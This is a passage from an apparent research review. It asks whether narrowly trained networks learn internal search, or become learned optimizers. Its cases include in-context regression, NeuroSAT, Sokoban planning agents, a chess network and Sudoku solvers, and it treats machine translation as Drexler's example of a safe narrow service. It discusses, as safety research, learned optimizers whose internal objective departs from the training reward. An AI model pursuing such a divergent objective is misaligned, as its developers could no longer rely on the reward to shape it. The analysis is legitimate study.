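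Wurgaft and colleagues argue that Raventós and colleagues drew the wrong conclusion by looking only at the distance from ridge. In their own regression runs with 256 and 512 problems, the network got closer to both estimators over 100,000 steps, but it approached the list estimator faster. They think it would probably start to move away from ridge with enough training. This is a fair objection to the claim that more training only ever favours ridge, but a faster approach to the list estimator doesn't show that the network would abandon ridge, and they did not observe a full switch in these runs. They also accept that the time needed for a switch could approach infinity when the estimators give nearly the same answers.

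In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence for two thresholds. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences generated by Markov chains, which move among ten states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each chain has its own table of these probabilities, and the number of chains in training corresponds to M. A memorising network identifies which stored chain generated the sequence, while a general one counts how often each state has followed the current one so far.

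The lower threshold was at about 94 chains, and it seems to depend on which of two circuits, or groups of components that work together, becomes useful first. That circuit then receives most of the further training. Below the threshold, the memorising circuit became useful first and the general one never formed. In tests of this account, slowing down the general circuit about doubled the threshold, and giving the network the identity of each chain, which made memorising faster, raised it tenfold. When 64 networks were trained with 94 chains each from different random starting points, some formed the general circuit quickly and others never did, so the variety of the task alone did not determine the outcome.

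Above the lower threshold, the general circuit formed first but later gave way to memorising. The time this took grew steeply with the number of chains, which suggested an upper threshold at which it would become infinite. Each halving of the distance to that threshold roughly quadrupled the time. Gibson and colleagues suggest that beyond it the network cannot store the chains reliably, so it keeps the general solution permanently. If so, limited capacity would be the answer to Carroll and colleagues' question. But the upper threshold is an extrapolation, because no finite training run can confirm that the network would never switch to memorising.

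*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) gives a theory of a simplified text-generating process in which, likewise, the general solution appears first if there are enough distinct topics. The general solution lasts longer when there are more topics, but the specialised solution eventually replaces it. The theory agrees closely with results from trained transformers.

Gibson and colleagues also found that, in the memorising networks, the second attention layer averaged information from across the sequence into a single vector that identified the chain, and a later component turned that vector into a prediction. When they replaced the vector with one from a different chain, the network's predictions followed that chain instead. So a network can match the list estimator's answers without any visible step that compares candidates, even though the estimator's formula scores each candidate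 separately. This weakens the case for calling such a network a learned optimizer, at least for this task.

### Images and other architectures

Similar thresholds occur outside regression. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made many classification problems from one set of handwritten digits. For each problem, they scrambled the pixels with a random linear transformation and shuffled the ten labels. The network received a series of scrambled images with their labels and had to classify the next image.

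When trained on few problems, the network recognised each scrambled image immediately and gained nothing from the examples. With more problems, it used the examples to identify which stored problem it faced, as the list estimator does. With at least 8,192 (2¹³), it could learn new problems from the examples. Although it had trained only on digits, it then classified 62% of clothing images correctly after 99 examples, compared with 10% for guessing. It classified only 19% of small colour photographs correctly. All the training problems have the same form and come from the same set of digits, so the original dataset tells us little about how general the resulting network will be.

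A network needs some minimum capacity to run a general learning algorithm, but capacity beyond that makes it easier to memorize instead. Kirsch and colleagues' finding that general learning required a large network is therefore compatible with the finding that larger networks need more problems before they generalize. Shrinking a network could either prevent a general solution or encourage one, depending on its original size.

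The order of a network's components matters too. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares two one-layer networks on regression problems with a curved rule. One applies a fixed nonlinear transformation before attention, and the other applies a trained one afterwards. On the same data, the network with the trained transformation usually needed fewer sequences to reach low error. The network with the fixed transformation could do better on familiar problems when the list was short and training was long.

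### The directions that problems span

M is the number of weight vectors and does not depend on how they are arranged. A million multiples of a single vector give a large M, but they vary along only one direction. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, note that earlier research measured diversity by the number of weight vectors or by the number of kinds of function, such as linear and quadratic. They instead group the training problems into families, each with its own set of directions, and measure diversity by the directions that the families do not share.

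Suppose each weight vector has three numbers. Half the training sequences use weights of the form (a, 0, 0) and half use (0, b, 0), with a and b chosen at random, so a vector such as (2, 1, 0) never appears in training. Kwon and colleagues prove that the best single layer of linear attention can still fit this vector, with only the noise left as error once it has enough examples. But the layer can't fit (0, 0, 1), however many examples it gets. Such a layer takes a gradient step with a separate step size for each direction, so the likely reason is that no training sequence requires a step in the third direction.

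Their theorem for the general case gives the error as

q × sin²θ + σ²,

where q is the number of directions in which the test weights vary and θ is the angle between those directions and the ones in training. With ten directions and an angle of 30 degrees, the error is 2.5 above the noise. At 90 degrees it is 10 above the noise, which is no better than always answering zero.

A six-layer version of GPT-2 followed the same pattern in experiments, and did so again with curves. After training on random multiples of three cosine waves, one wave at a time, the network could fit mixtures of all three. A network trained on only one wave could not fit the others.

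Directions also affect how fast a network learns. If two families share some directions but not all, training uses the shared ones more often, so the network learns them first and then learns the rest quickly. Kwon and colleagues used an approximate calculation to estimate that this can shorten the slowest part of training by about 17% compared with drawing problems evenly from all the directions. Training on related tasks together may therefore produce a general solution sooner.

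A network can still memorise its training problems when they span the right directions. In Raventós and colleagues' experiment, eight random weight vectors almost always span every direction, yet the networks still memorised when they were trained on 64. Kwon and colleagues' theorems don't cover this outcome because they concern a single linear layer, which cannot store a list and choose from it. For a network that can memorise, the number of problems influences whether it learns to fit new rules, and the directions of those problems limit which new rules it can fit.

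## Single tasks on which networks have learned to search

Regression is unusually easy to solve at run time because a formula gives the best-fitting rule directly from the examples. Most puzzles have no such formula, so a solver has to try possibilities or work through long chains of deductions. Several research groups have trained networks on a single puzzle or game, with fixed rules and a fixed output format, and then examined the networks' internals for signs of search. If varied instances favour search, as they do in the toy model, at least some of these networks should have learned to search.

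### Satisfiability problems with a yes-or-no answer

*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) describes NeuroSAT, a network trained on the satisfiability problem. Each instance is a list of clauses such as "A or not B", and a solution must make all of them true. NeuroSAT outputs only whether a solution exists. It trained on millions of random problems with 10 to 40 variables. The problems came in pairs that differed only in whether one variable in one clause had a "not" in front of it, yet one problem in each pair had a solution and the other didn't. The pairing was meant to stop the network from scoring well by relying on crude statistics.

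NeuroSAT keeps a list of numbers for each clause, variable and negated variable. In each round, it updates the clauses using the variables they contain, then updates the variables using their clauses. In training, it ran for 26 rounds. On new problems with 40 variables, it was right about whether a solution existed 85% of the time. Its output typically leaned weakly towards "no" for several rounds and then, if the problem had a solution, often switched abruptly to a confident "yes".

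When NeuroSAT switched to "yes", the numbers for the variables separated into two clusters. Selsam and colleagues read one cluster as true and the other as false, which gave a working solution for 70% of the solvable problems. NeuroSAT answered "yes" to 73% of the solvable problems, so it had found a solution to nearly all of those it answered correctly. Its training data contained no solutions, and 40 variables allow about a trillion combinations of true and false.

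The network could solve harder problems when it ran for more rounds. On problems with 200 variables, it solved under 10% of the solvable ones in 26 rounds and 25% in about four times as many. It also solved 85% of 4,888 problems that the researchers had translated from puzzles about graphs, such as colouring the points so that no two connected points match.

This is strong evidence that NeuroSAT finds solutions, but weaker evidence about how it finds them. Selsam and colleagues did not work out the algorithm or show that the network represents a score such as the number of unsatisfied clauses. The search isn't systematic, and on an unsolvable problem it just continues. The architecture probably helped a lot, since it repeatedly applies the same update to every variable. An LSTM they tried did no better than chance, even on its training problems.

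They also trained the same architecture on a second dataset, in which every unsolvable problem contained one of three small contradictions among otherwise random clauses. This network got every test answer right, apparently by recognising the three contradictions instead of looking for solutions. The problems still varied almost endlessly, but most of that variation was irrelevant to the answer. Restricting the task removed the search here, as Hubinger and colleagues hoped it might. But the two datasets have the same kind of input and the same one-bit output, so a developer could easily overlook the difference between them.

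### Plans inside Sokoban agents

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents by reinforcement learning on 900,000 generated levels. The agents output only their next move. The best all-round network, a version of the DRC architecture, has three layers, each with a memory for every square of the grid. It runs through these layers three times before each move. It has no simulator of the game and no built-in planning method.

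This network solved 99% of new levels. On harder levels, its success rate rose by about 5% when the researchers made it wait a few steps before moving. They took this as a sign of planning, although a network might benefit from extra time for other reasons.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans directly. They trained linear read-outs on the network's memory of each square to predict which way, if any, the agent would next push a box off that square. They trained others to predict the agent's own movements. When drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they sometimes changed when the first route turned out to be blocked.

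To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the agent itself in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. They changed the network's memory so that the short route read as "never" and the long route had an arrow at its start. For comparison, they made changes of similar size using random read-outs. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

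| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained read-out | Agent's route, random read-out | Box's route, trained read-out | Box's route, random read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

So the plans affect what the agent does, but this doesn't show that the agent chooses between plans. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) defined search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but found no sign that the network compared plans by value. They concluded, with low confidence, that it didn't search in this sense.

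The agent sometimes walked in circles early in a level, even though every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and making it wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent had apparently learned to give up some reward for more time to compute.

A year later, a group with several of the same members published *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which traced most of the plan to sets of activations that each stand for movement in one direction. Some of the network's weights extend a route square by square. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed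 active. Erasing the stored values in the 59 sets that hold plans lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other sets.

The 2025 paper concludes that the network is a learned optimizer that acts as an agent, and that the activations work somewhat like estimates of value. This is the most detailed case for a learned optimizer so far, but the comparison to value slightly overstates the resemblance, because each step reduces the reward, yet the activations don't get weaker as a route gets longer. The agent prefers short routes mainly because they connect box and target sooner, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer of two routes. It is debatable whether this counts as an explicit objective, and whether planning inside a game counts as steering the world. However, the network's preference for short routes comes from something other than the reward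 developers used, even if the difference is harmless here.

Guez and colleagues also varied the number of training levels. With 10,000 levels, the DRC network's success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. For a smaller version with one layer and one pass per move, the gap was 33.5 points. With only 1,000 levels, agents did worse even on the levels they trained on, perhaps because they had fewer easy levels to learn from first. Bush and colleagues, like both Taufeeque papers, studied agents trained on the large set of levels, so these studies don't show whether an agent trained on 1,000 levels would also plan.

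### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an external tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each square as a token and outputs a probability for every legal move. Without the external search, it is still rated above 2600 on the website Lichess.

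The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker one did not. To see which squares mattered, they replaced the activations on one square at a time with activations from a slightly different position. The square where the player's piece would land on their next turn, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Replacing its activations in the tenth layer reduced the odds of the right move enough to turn a 50% probability into 13%. A simple read-out could also predict that later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

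One attention head often passed information from the later move's square to the first move's square. Blocking that single connection, out of about 1.5 million attention entries, lowered a 50% probability to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles. This is good evidence that the network uses future moves to choose the current one. But look-ahead was especially likely in these puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play.

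Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found some evidence that a chess network considers more than one line of play. In puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares for one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz could also read the player's fourth move from the network, though not very accurately. How far the network looked ahead depended heavily on the kind of position.

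A network can find the right move internally and still play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) identified 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Look-ahead seemed to work normally in these positions. In 97% of them, the network estimated its winning chances as higher after the right move than after the one it chose. Later layers had shifted towards safer play, and when the researchers pushed the activations away from it, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

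The network therefore combines look-ahead with heuristics that can override it, which fits neither side of the 2019 debate about tree search and heuristics in chess well. Leela is weaker evidence for the toy model than NeuroSAT or Sokoban, because its training targets came from an external tree search. Training therefore rewarded it for predicting the results of a search, not just for playing varied positions well.

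### Recursive networks for Sudoku and mazes

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, is a 2025 network with 27 million parameters that takes in a puzzle grid and outputs the completed grid. It runs the same layers repeatedly and can revise its answer up to 16 times. Its developers trained separate versions on about a thousand hard Sudoku puzzles and about a thousand mazes. They also used many reshuffled copies of each Sudoku puzzle, so that version trained on far more than a thousand different grids. The Tiny Recursive Model, from later that year, gets good results with a smaller, simpler network of the same general kind.

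Ren and Liu (2026) think HRM is guessing rather than reasoning, although solving new Sudoku puzzles after so few examples looks like a clear case of learned search. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, they report that HRM can fail on a puzzle with only one empty cell. They also found that its answers tend to become correct suddenly, at one critical step, rather than improving steadily, and that the network can settle on more than one stable state. They raised its score on a set of very hard puzzles from 55.0% to 96.9% by improving the guesses with more varied training data, and by collecting more guesses from altered inputs and different versions of the network.

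A system that makes many guesses and picks a good one could reasonably be said to search, but procedures outside the network produced much of the extra guessing here. The failures on nearly complete grids are hard to explain if the network applies the rules of Sudoku, though such grids may have been very unlike its training data.

HRM's repeated revision of its answers seems to matter more than the hierarchy in its name. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compares it with networks of similar size that also revise their answers repeatedly but have no hierarchy. At their best, two of these solved 51.4% and 48.4% of 500 new Sudoku puzzles, not far from HRM's usual score. As training continued, their scores fell to 25.4% and 9.6%. This could be another case of a general solution giving way to memorising, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that.

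Other recursive networks appear to make deductions in order. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) trained networks on 180,000 Sudoku puzzles and graded each test puzzle by the number of rounds of deduction that a simple solver needed. One network with 1.1 million parameters took longer to solve puzzles that needed more rounds, with a correlation of 0.85. A recursive network about a tenth the size was more accurate at every level of difficulty.

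Even this might not be search. If only one digit fits a cell, a solver can fill it in without considering alternatives, and it can repeat this step many times without searching. A network can therefore gain a lot from computing at run time on Sudoku without clearly being a learned optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

### Graph search and misleading examples

Finding a route through a network of points is one of the simplest search problems. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a list of one-way connections, a start and a goal, and trained them to output the next point on a route. They trained each transformer on 883 million examples with up to 41 points, but varied how they generated the examples from one transformer to another.

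In ordinary random graphs, the goal was usually only one or two steps away. A transformer trained on these graphs did badly when it had to look further ahead, even at distances that occurred in training. Another transformer was trained on the same number of examples, but with equal numbers at each distance and no useful shortcuts. It solved nearly every example, including those from the ordinary random graphs, so the difference must come from what the training examples contained.

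Saparov and colleagues found that the successful transformer searches from all points at once. For each point, the network stores the other points reachable from it. If point 1 leads to point 3, and point 3 leads to point 5, the next layer records that point 1 leads to point 5. Because each layer joins routes that earlier layers have already found, the distance the network can cover grows exponentially with depth. This is a search method, although it finds which points are reachable and doesn't score complete plans against each other.

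Transformers had more trouble learning the task as the graphs got larger, and adding parameters didn't help. Letting them write out intermediate steps made learning easier, but they still had trouble with larger graphs. The results show that varied instances aren't enough if training can't find the algorithm. Because these were small networks trained from scratch on one puzzle, the results don't establish a limit on today's language models.

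Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They studied the simpler question of whether two points are connected, and proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can answer it when no two connected points are more than 3ᴸ steps apart (9 steps for two layers, 27 for three). Training examples within this limit push the network towards the general algorithm, while examples beyond it favour a crude rule based on how many connections each point has.

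When the researchers removed examples that were too large, both simplified and standard transformers learned the exact algorithm. This is a problem for task restriction, because narrowing the training data made a general procedure more likely. Graph shape also matters. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalization on graphs made of separate chains.

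### How many game levels agents need

Procgen is a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced it to test how well agents play levels they haven't seen. A game's levels differ in layout, appearance and starting positions, but the agent always chooses from the same 15 actions. In the standard test, an agent trains on 200 levels in easy mode or 500 in hard mode, then plays levels from the full range.

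According to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), agents trained on a few hundred levels with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, do significantly worse on new levels in every game. Sokoban agents had a similar problem with small training sets, and how much worse they did on new levels depended on both the network and the number of training levels. Reinforcement learning also gives an agent much less information per level than a Sudoku network gets from a completed grid, which may partly explain why training on a thousand puzzles leads to better generalization than training on a few hundred levels.

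Better generalization in Procgen wouldn't necessarily mean that an agent had learned to search. In many video games, a player can handle a new level with good reflexes and a few rules about what to avoid. Poor generalization wouldn't rule out search either, since an agent could plan well but fail because it misreads an unfamiliar background.

Behaviour that looks like planning can be hard to interpret even when every level is new. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to find food and water and avoid predators in large, randomly generated arenas. The agents explored first and then returned directly to places they had found, while a network without recurrent memory did much worse. But the agents could see only a small area at a time, so they needed memory whether or not they planned.

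### What predicts search

The number of instances alone is a poor predictor of whether a network learns to search. In the work of Selsam and colleagues and of Saparov and colleagues, the same kind of network learned either a search or a shortcut, depending on whether something simpler than a search could score well on the examples it saw. More instances help mainly when they include cases where the shortcut fails.

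The variety of required solutions is a better predictor, but only if we count what the network has to find before it can answer. The output is one bit in both satisfiability datasets. The intermediate result is up to 40 bits when the network has to find a solution with 40 variables, but under two bits when it has to recognise one of three contradictions. Counting intermediate results requires knowing how a network could solve the task, which is much harder for less structured tasks than for logic puzzles.

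A network's architecture and run-time computation affect whether it learns to search and how far it can search. NeuroSAT and the DRC agents repeat the same local update many times, which suits their puzzles well. Repetition isn't essential, since Leela's network passes through its layers only once, and Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence. But a network needs enough layers or rounds of updates for its problem. Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

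Researchers mostly chose puzzles where search would be useful, so we can't infer from these cases how often narrow tasks lead to search. But the networks that learned to search each had only one task, so giving each system a single task would not prevent search. Simple shortcuts prevented it in some experiments, but a developer would not usually want to rely on them. A service that uses a shortcut gives wrong answers whenever the shortcut stops working, and fixing this may require training on the examples that favour search.

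## Machine translation as a narrow service that needs broad knowledge

Translation is Drexler's main example of a safe AI service. Unlike Sudoku or mazes, it has no short list of rules that separates good answers from bad ones, and almost any fact about the world can matter to translating some sentence. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel concluded from this that machines would never translate as well as people. Drexler makes the same observation but concludes that a system can know an enormous amount and still do only one job.

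### The box in the pen

The best-known example comes from Bar-Hillel's *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). A boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and the text continues, "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Other languages almost always have separate words for these, so a translator has to choose. Readers choose the playpen without noticing, because they know roughly how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are. Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, adds that readers need a way to use those facts, such as the rule that a thing inside another thing is normally smaller.

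Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start research on machine translation, had suggested settling a word's meaning by looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers. More text doesn't help a machine that has no information about the size of playpens. Lists of associated words don't solve the problem either. A rule that interprets "pen" as a writing pen whenever "inkstand" is nearby gets "The pen was in the inkstand" right but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

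Colleagues told Bar-Hillel that someone could give the machine the missing facts. He answered that it would then need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical" because there is no end to the facts people know. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them all in memory, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for getting a machine to do the same in similar circumstances.

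This is close to the argument that varied instances favour working out each case at run time. No table can hold an infinite number of facts, so a good translator, human or machine, has to derive some of them while reading. But deriving a fact doesn't necessarily require a search, and the inference about the box takes only a step or two.

Macklovitch points out that one can read Bar-Hillel's conclusion narrowly, as a claim that translation can't be both fully automatic and reliably good as long as such sentences turn up occasionally, because a person has to check the output. One can also read it broadly, as a claim that this will never change, and Bar-Hillel did write in 1962 that machine quality "will never approach that of qualified human translators". In the mid-1990s Macklovitch still thought Bar-Hillel was almost entirely right. Machines had at most about 5% of the translation market.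 They did well mainly where readers would accept rough output, or where the subject was so narrow that few ambiguities remained, as with METEO, Canada's system for translating weather forecasts.

The broad prediction has since failed. In the 2025 contest at WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, professional annotators judged both human and machine translations. The human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) also reports that machines now surpass the human reference translations in accuracy, but that system rankings vary with the evaluation method.

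Bar-Hillel was right that translating ordinary sentences takes knowledge of the world, but wrong that nobody could supply a machine with that knowledge. Networks picked up much of the encyclopedia's content by learning to predict text, so nobody had to write it.

In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), Bar-Hillel warned that developers might settle for smooth output that was wrong perhaps 5% of the time. He worried that the smoothness would hide errors and a reader might act on one. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Tencent, describes a check of 5,000 real-world translations by the company's previous model, which found at least one inaccuracy in 56% of them. Readers can rarely detect such errors from the fluency of the text. The new model reduced the share of translations with outright mistranslations by 43%.

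### Broad knowledge and a bounded task

Drexler is encouraged by translation's need for knowledge because it suggests that developers can restrict a system by training it hard for one task, without limiting what it knows. If they optimize a translation system for both quality and efficiency, all of its computation should go into applying its knowledge to translation. He writes that even superintelligent knowledge "need not in itself lead to strategic behavior".

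His technical examples were Google's systems of 2016 and 2017. One network with 278 million weights handled 12 language pairs and came reasonably close to the best networks trained on a single pair. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal representations across languages, which suggests that the network had learned something about meaning as well as wording. Another system divided its work among many modules, which specialised during training.

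Drexler expected future modules for chemistry, history and mathematics to overlap, since a module that translates chemistry textbooks would do better if it could draw on one trained on mathematics. Developers would choose the boundaries between modules for efficiency rather than to limit any module's knowledge. If so, dividing a translation service into smaller services would not produce parts with safely limited knowledge.

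The argument is persuasive about knowledge, since understanding poisons well enough to translate a toxicology paper does not give a system a reason to poison anyone. It is less persuasive about learned optimizers, because pressure for efficiency would not remove an internal search that helps with translation.

Drexler expects a wide range of tasks to resemble translation in this respect but calls the exact range an open question. He contrasts them with unconstrained profit-making by autonomous corporations, where the same broad understanding could create enormous risks. One plausible explanation for the difference is that the source text determines what counts as a good translation, so someone can score the output without waiting to see its effects. Transcription can be scored the same way, but running a company can't, because profit depends on what customers and competitors do next.

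### The knowledge that translators use

The number of possible translations of a sentence, like the number of possible moves in chess, is a poor guide to how hard it is to pick the right one. Bar-Hillel estimated that a Russian sentence of 20 words might have a few tens of thousands of possible English renderings, which is about 15 bits of choice. If better methods left only four ambiguous words with three renderings each, there would be 81 combinations, or about six bits. Bar-Hillel called it a fallacy to conclude that most of the work would then be done, because the remaining choices would take many times more effort than all the earlier ones.

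Pronouns require similar inferences. In the earlier sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it's too big", English uses the same pronoun for both objects. In French, the word for trophy is masculine and the word for suitcase is feminine, so a translator has to work out which object is too big before choosing "il" or "elle". The correct pronoun here is "il", but it would be "elle" if the sentence said "small" instead of "big".

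Current systems still miss some inferences of this kind. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples that most leading systems fail. One is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse literally means "sister", so it is wrong for two men, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used it.

Translating names often depends on memory more than inference. The French edition of *The Catcher in the Rye* is called *L'Attrape-cœurs*, roughly "the heart-catcher", and Germans call Lake Constance the Bodensee. A translator who hasn't come across these names can't work them out from the English.

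Register, meaning how formal or casual a text is, depends on who is speaking to whom. English "you" becomes "tu" or "vous" in French, and the right choice may not be clear from the sentence alone. For its 2026 contest, WMT considered testing whether systems could follow instructions about formality and reproduce a writer's slang, stretched-out words and excited punctuation.

Translating technical texts requires specialist vocabulary. *HardMTBench* (2026) consists of 10,000 pairs of Chinese and English texts from 12 fields that demand a lot of knowledge. The scores of 22 systems were about twice as spread out on it as on a standard general test, and the systems ranked in a different order. They had particular trouble with terminology and historical texts.

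Restricting a system to one field makes vocabulary easier but creates a risk that Bar-Hillel noticed. If a Russian word has the same English equivalent in nearly every chemistry paper, a system with a chemistry glossary will get the rare exception wrong, and the result may read so naturally that an editor has no reason to question it.

The failures that Zouhar and colleagues collected are only partly due to missing knowledge. Each example has rules that a correct translation must satisfy, such as not using the feminine word for the nurses. On average, language models passed 7.2% of the examples when they saw only the text and 89.8% when they also saw the rules. When the models first wrote their own rules, they passed 12.9%. Many of the human-written rules come close to giving away the answer, so the models knew less than the improvement implies. But the improvement still suggests that much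 of the difficulty is noticing that a simple-looking sentence contains a problem.

### General models and dedicated systems

The best of 60 systems at WMT in 2025 was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that also writes code and answers medical questions, rather than a system that only translates. It came out ahead of other models in 14 language pairs.

Tencent has since tested its dedicated model, Hy-MT3, on texts from the 2026 contest. The largest version uses about three billion of its weights at a time, far fewer than the leading general models. The table shows some of the results on a scale from 0 to 100. AI judges produced both sets of scores, and "with reasoning" means the model wrote out its thinking before translating.

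| System | Type | TransRubric score | GEMBA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with reasoning | General | 92.6 | 83.5 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, with reasoning | General | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | General | 89.2 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | General | 86.9 | 81.3 |
| Hy-MT3, largest version | Dedicated | 85.6 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | General | 83.7 | 79.2 |
| Microsoft Translator | Commercial service | 66.5 | 67.0 |

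The dedicated model nearly matches the best general models that translate without reasoning first, and it costs much less to run. So a developer can build an excellent system that only translates, though it still has to handle every subject people write about, in 102 languages.

Reasoning, which uses more computation at run time, seems to improve translation, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. With reasoning, DeepSeek's model gained nine points on TransRubric, but it is also one of the two judges behind that score. On GEMBA, which uses a different judge, it gained about four. The two methods give conflicting results for translation between Mandarin and several other languages of China, such as Tibetan and Uyghur. There, reasoning raised the TransRubric score of another general model, Kimi-K3.1-Pro, from 76.9 to 90.9, but its GEMBA score fell slightly, from 68.5 to 68.1.

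### Google Translate and Gemini

Google Translate has moved from specialised methods towards general models. According to *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026), the service started in 2006 with statistical methods, including language models that recorded how often words and short phrases occur. It switched to neural networks in 2016 and now also uses Gemini. It covers almost 250 languages, and more than a billion people a month use Google to translate about a trillion words.

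Google brought Gemini to text translation in December 2025, initially in the United States and India and for translation between English and nearly 20 languages. Google said the change would help most with idioms, slang and local expressions, such as "stealing my thunder", which makes little sense when translated word for word. Android Authority (2025) noted that the company didn't specify which Gemini model it used. Google also hasn't said in its announcements that Gemini handles all of the languages, and smaller models probably handle some of the translation, since people can download some languages for offline use.

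Google Translate also does more than translate text. *New AI-powered live translation and language learning tools in Google Translate* (Sheets, 2025) announced live conversations and a language-practice feature, both based on Gemini. Live translation has since expanded to more than 70 languages, and users can ask for alternative translations or get feedback on their pronunciation. Someone practising Spanish with the app is using it as a tutor. The general model behind the service can do far more than any of these features require, which raises separate safety questions.

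### Search over candidate translations

Many translation systems run a search that their developers wrote, whatever happens inside their networks. A language model gives a probability for each possible next word, based on the source text and the words chosen so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen words gives the probability of the whole translation. The simplest search takes the most likely word at every step, but this can miss the most likely translation.

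Suppose a translation can begin with word A, with probability 0.6, or word B, with probability 0.4. The best continuation has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. The best translation starting with A then has probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the best one starting with B has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so choosing the more probable first word leads to a less probable translation. Beam search avoids this mistake by keeping several partial translations. At each step it extends all of them, then discards all but the most probable few.

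The most probable wording can still be a bad choice, because a correct meaning may be split among several wordings. Minimum Bayes risk decoding deals with this by choosing the candidate that is most similar, on average, to everything the model might have said. If u(y, y′) is the similarity between two translations and p(y′) is the probability of y′, the method picks the y that maximizes

Σ p(y′) × u(y, y′).

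Suppose a model has three candidate translations of Bar-Hillel's sentence. In two of them, which differ slightly in wording, the box is in a playpen, and each has a probability of 0.3. In the third, the box is in a writing pen, and the probability is 0.4. Let the similarity be 1 between a candidate and itself, 0.8 between the two playpen versions, and 0.3 between either of those and the writing-pen version.

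| Candidate | Probability | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Playpen, first wording | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| Playpen, second wording | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| Writing pen | 0.4 | 0.58 |

Picking the most probable candidate would give a translation that means a writing pen. Minimum Bayes risk decoding gives one that means a playpen, because the model puts 60% of its probability on translations with that meaning. In practice, a system samples some candidates and averages over the sample.

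Other systems use a separate network to estimate the quality of each candidate. The system in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) generates candidates by repeatedly asking a language model to refine its translation. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs and vote for the better one. With ten candidates, comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons. On the 2025 contest texts, pairwise voting worked clearly better than scoring each candidate separately.

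A system like this meets much of Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, because it searches through candidates for ones that score well. It isn't a learned optimizer, since people wrote the search and chose how to score the results. If choosing among candidates improves translations, a network that did something similar internally would presumably also do better in training, but none of these results shows that any translation network does this.

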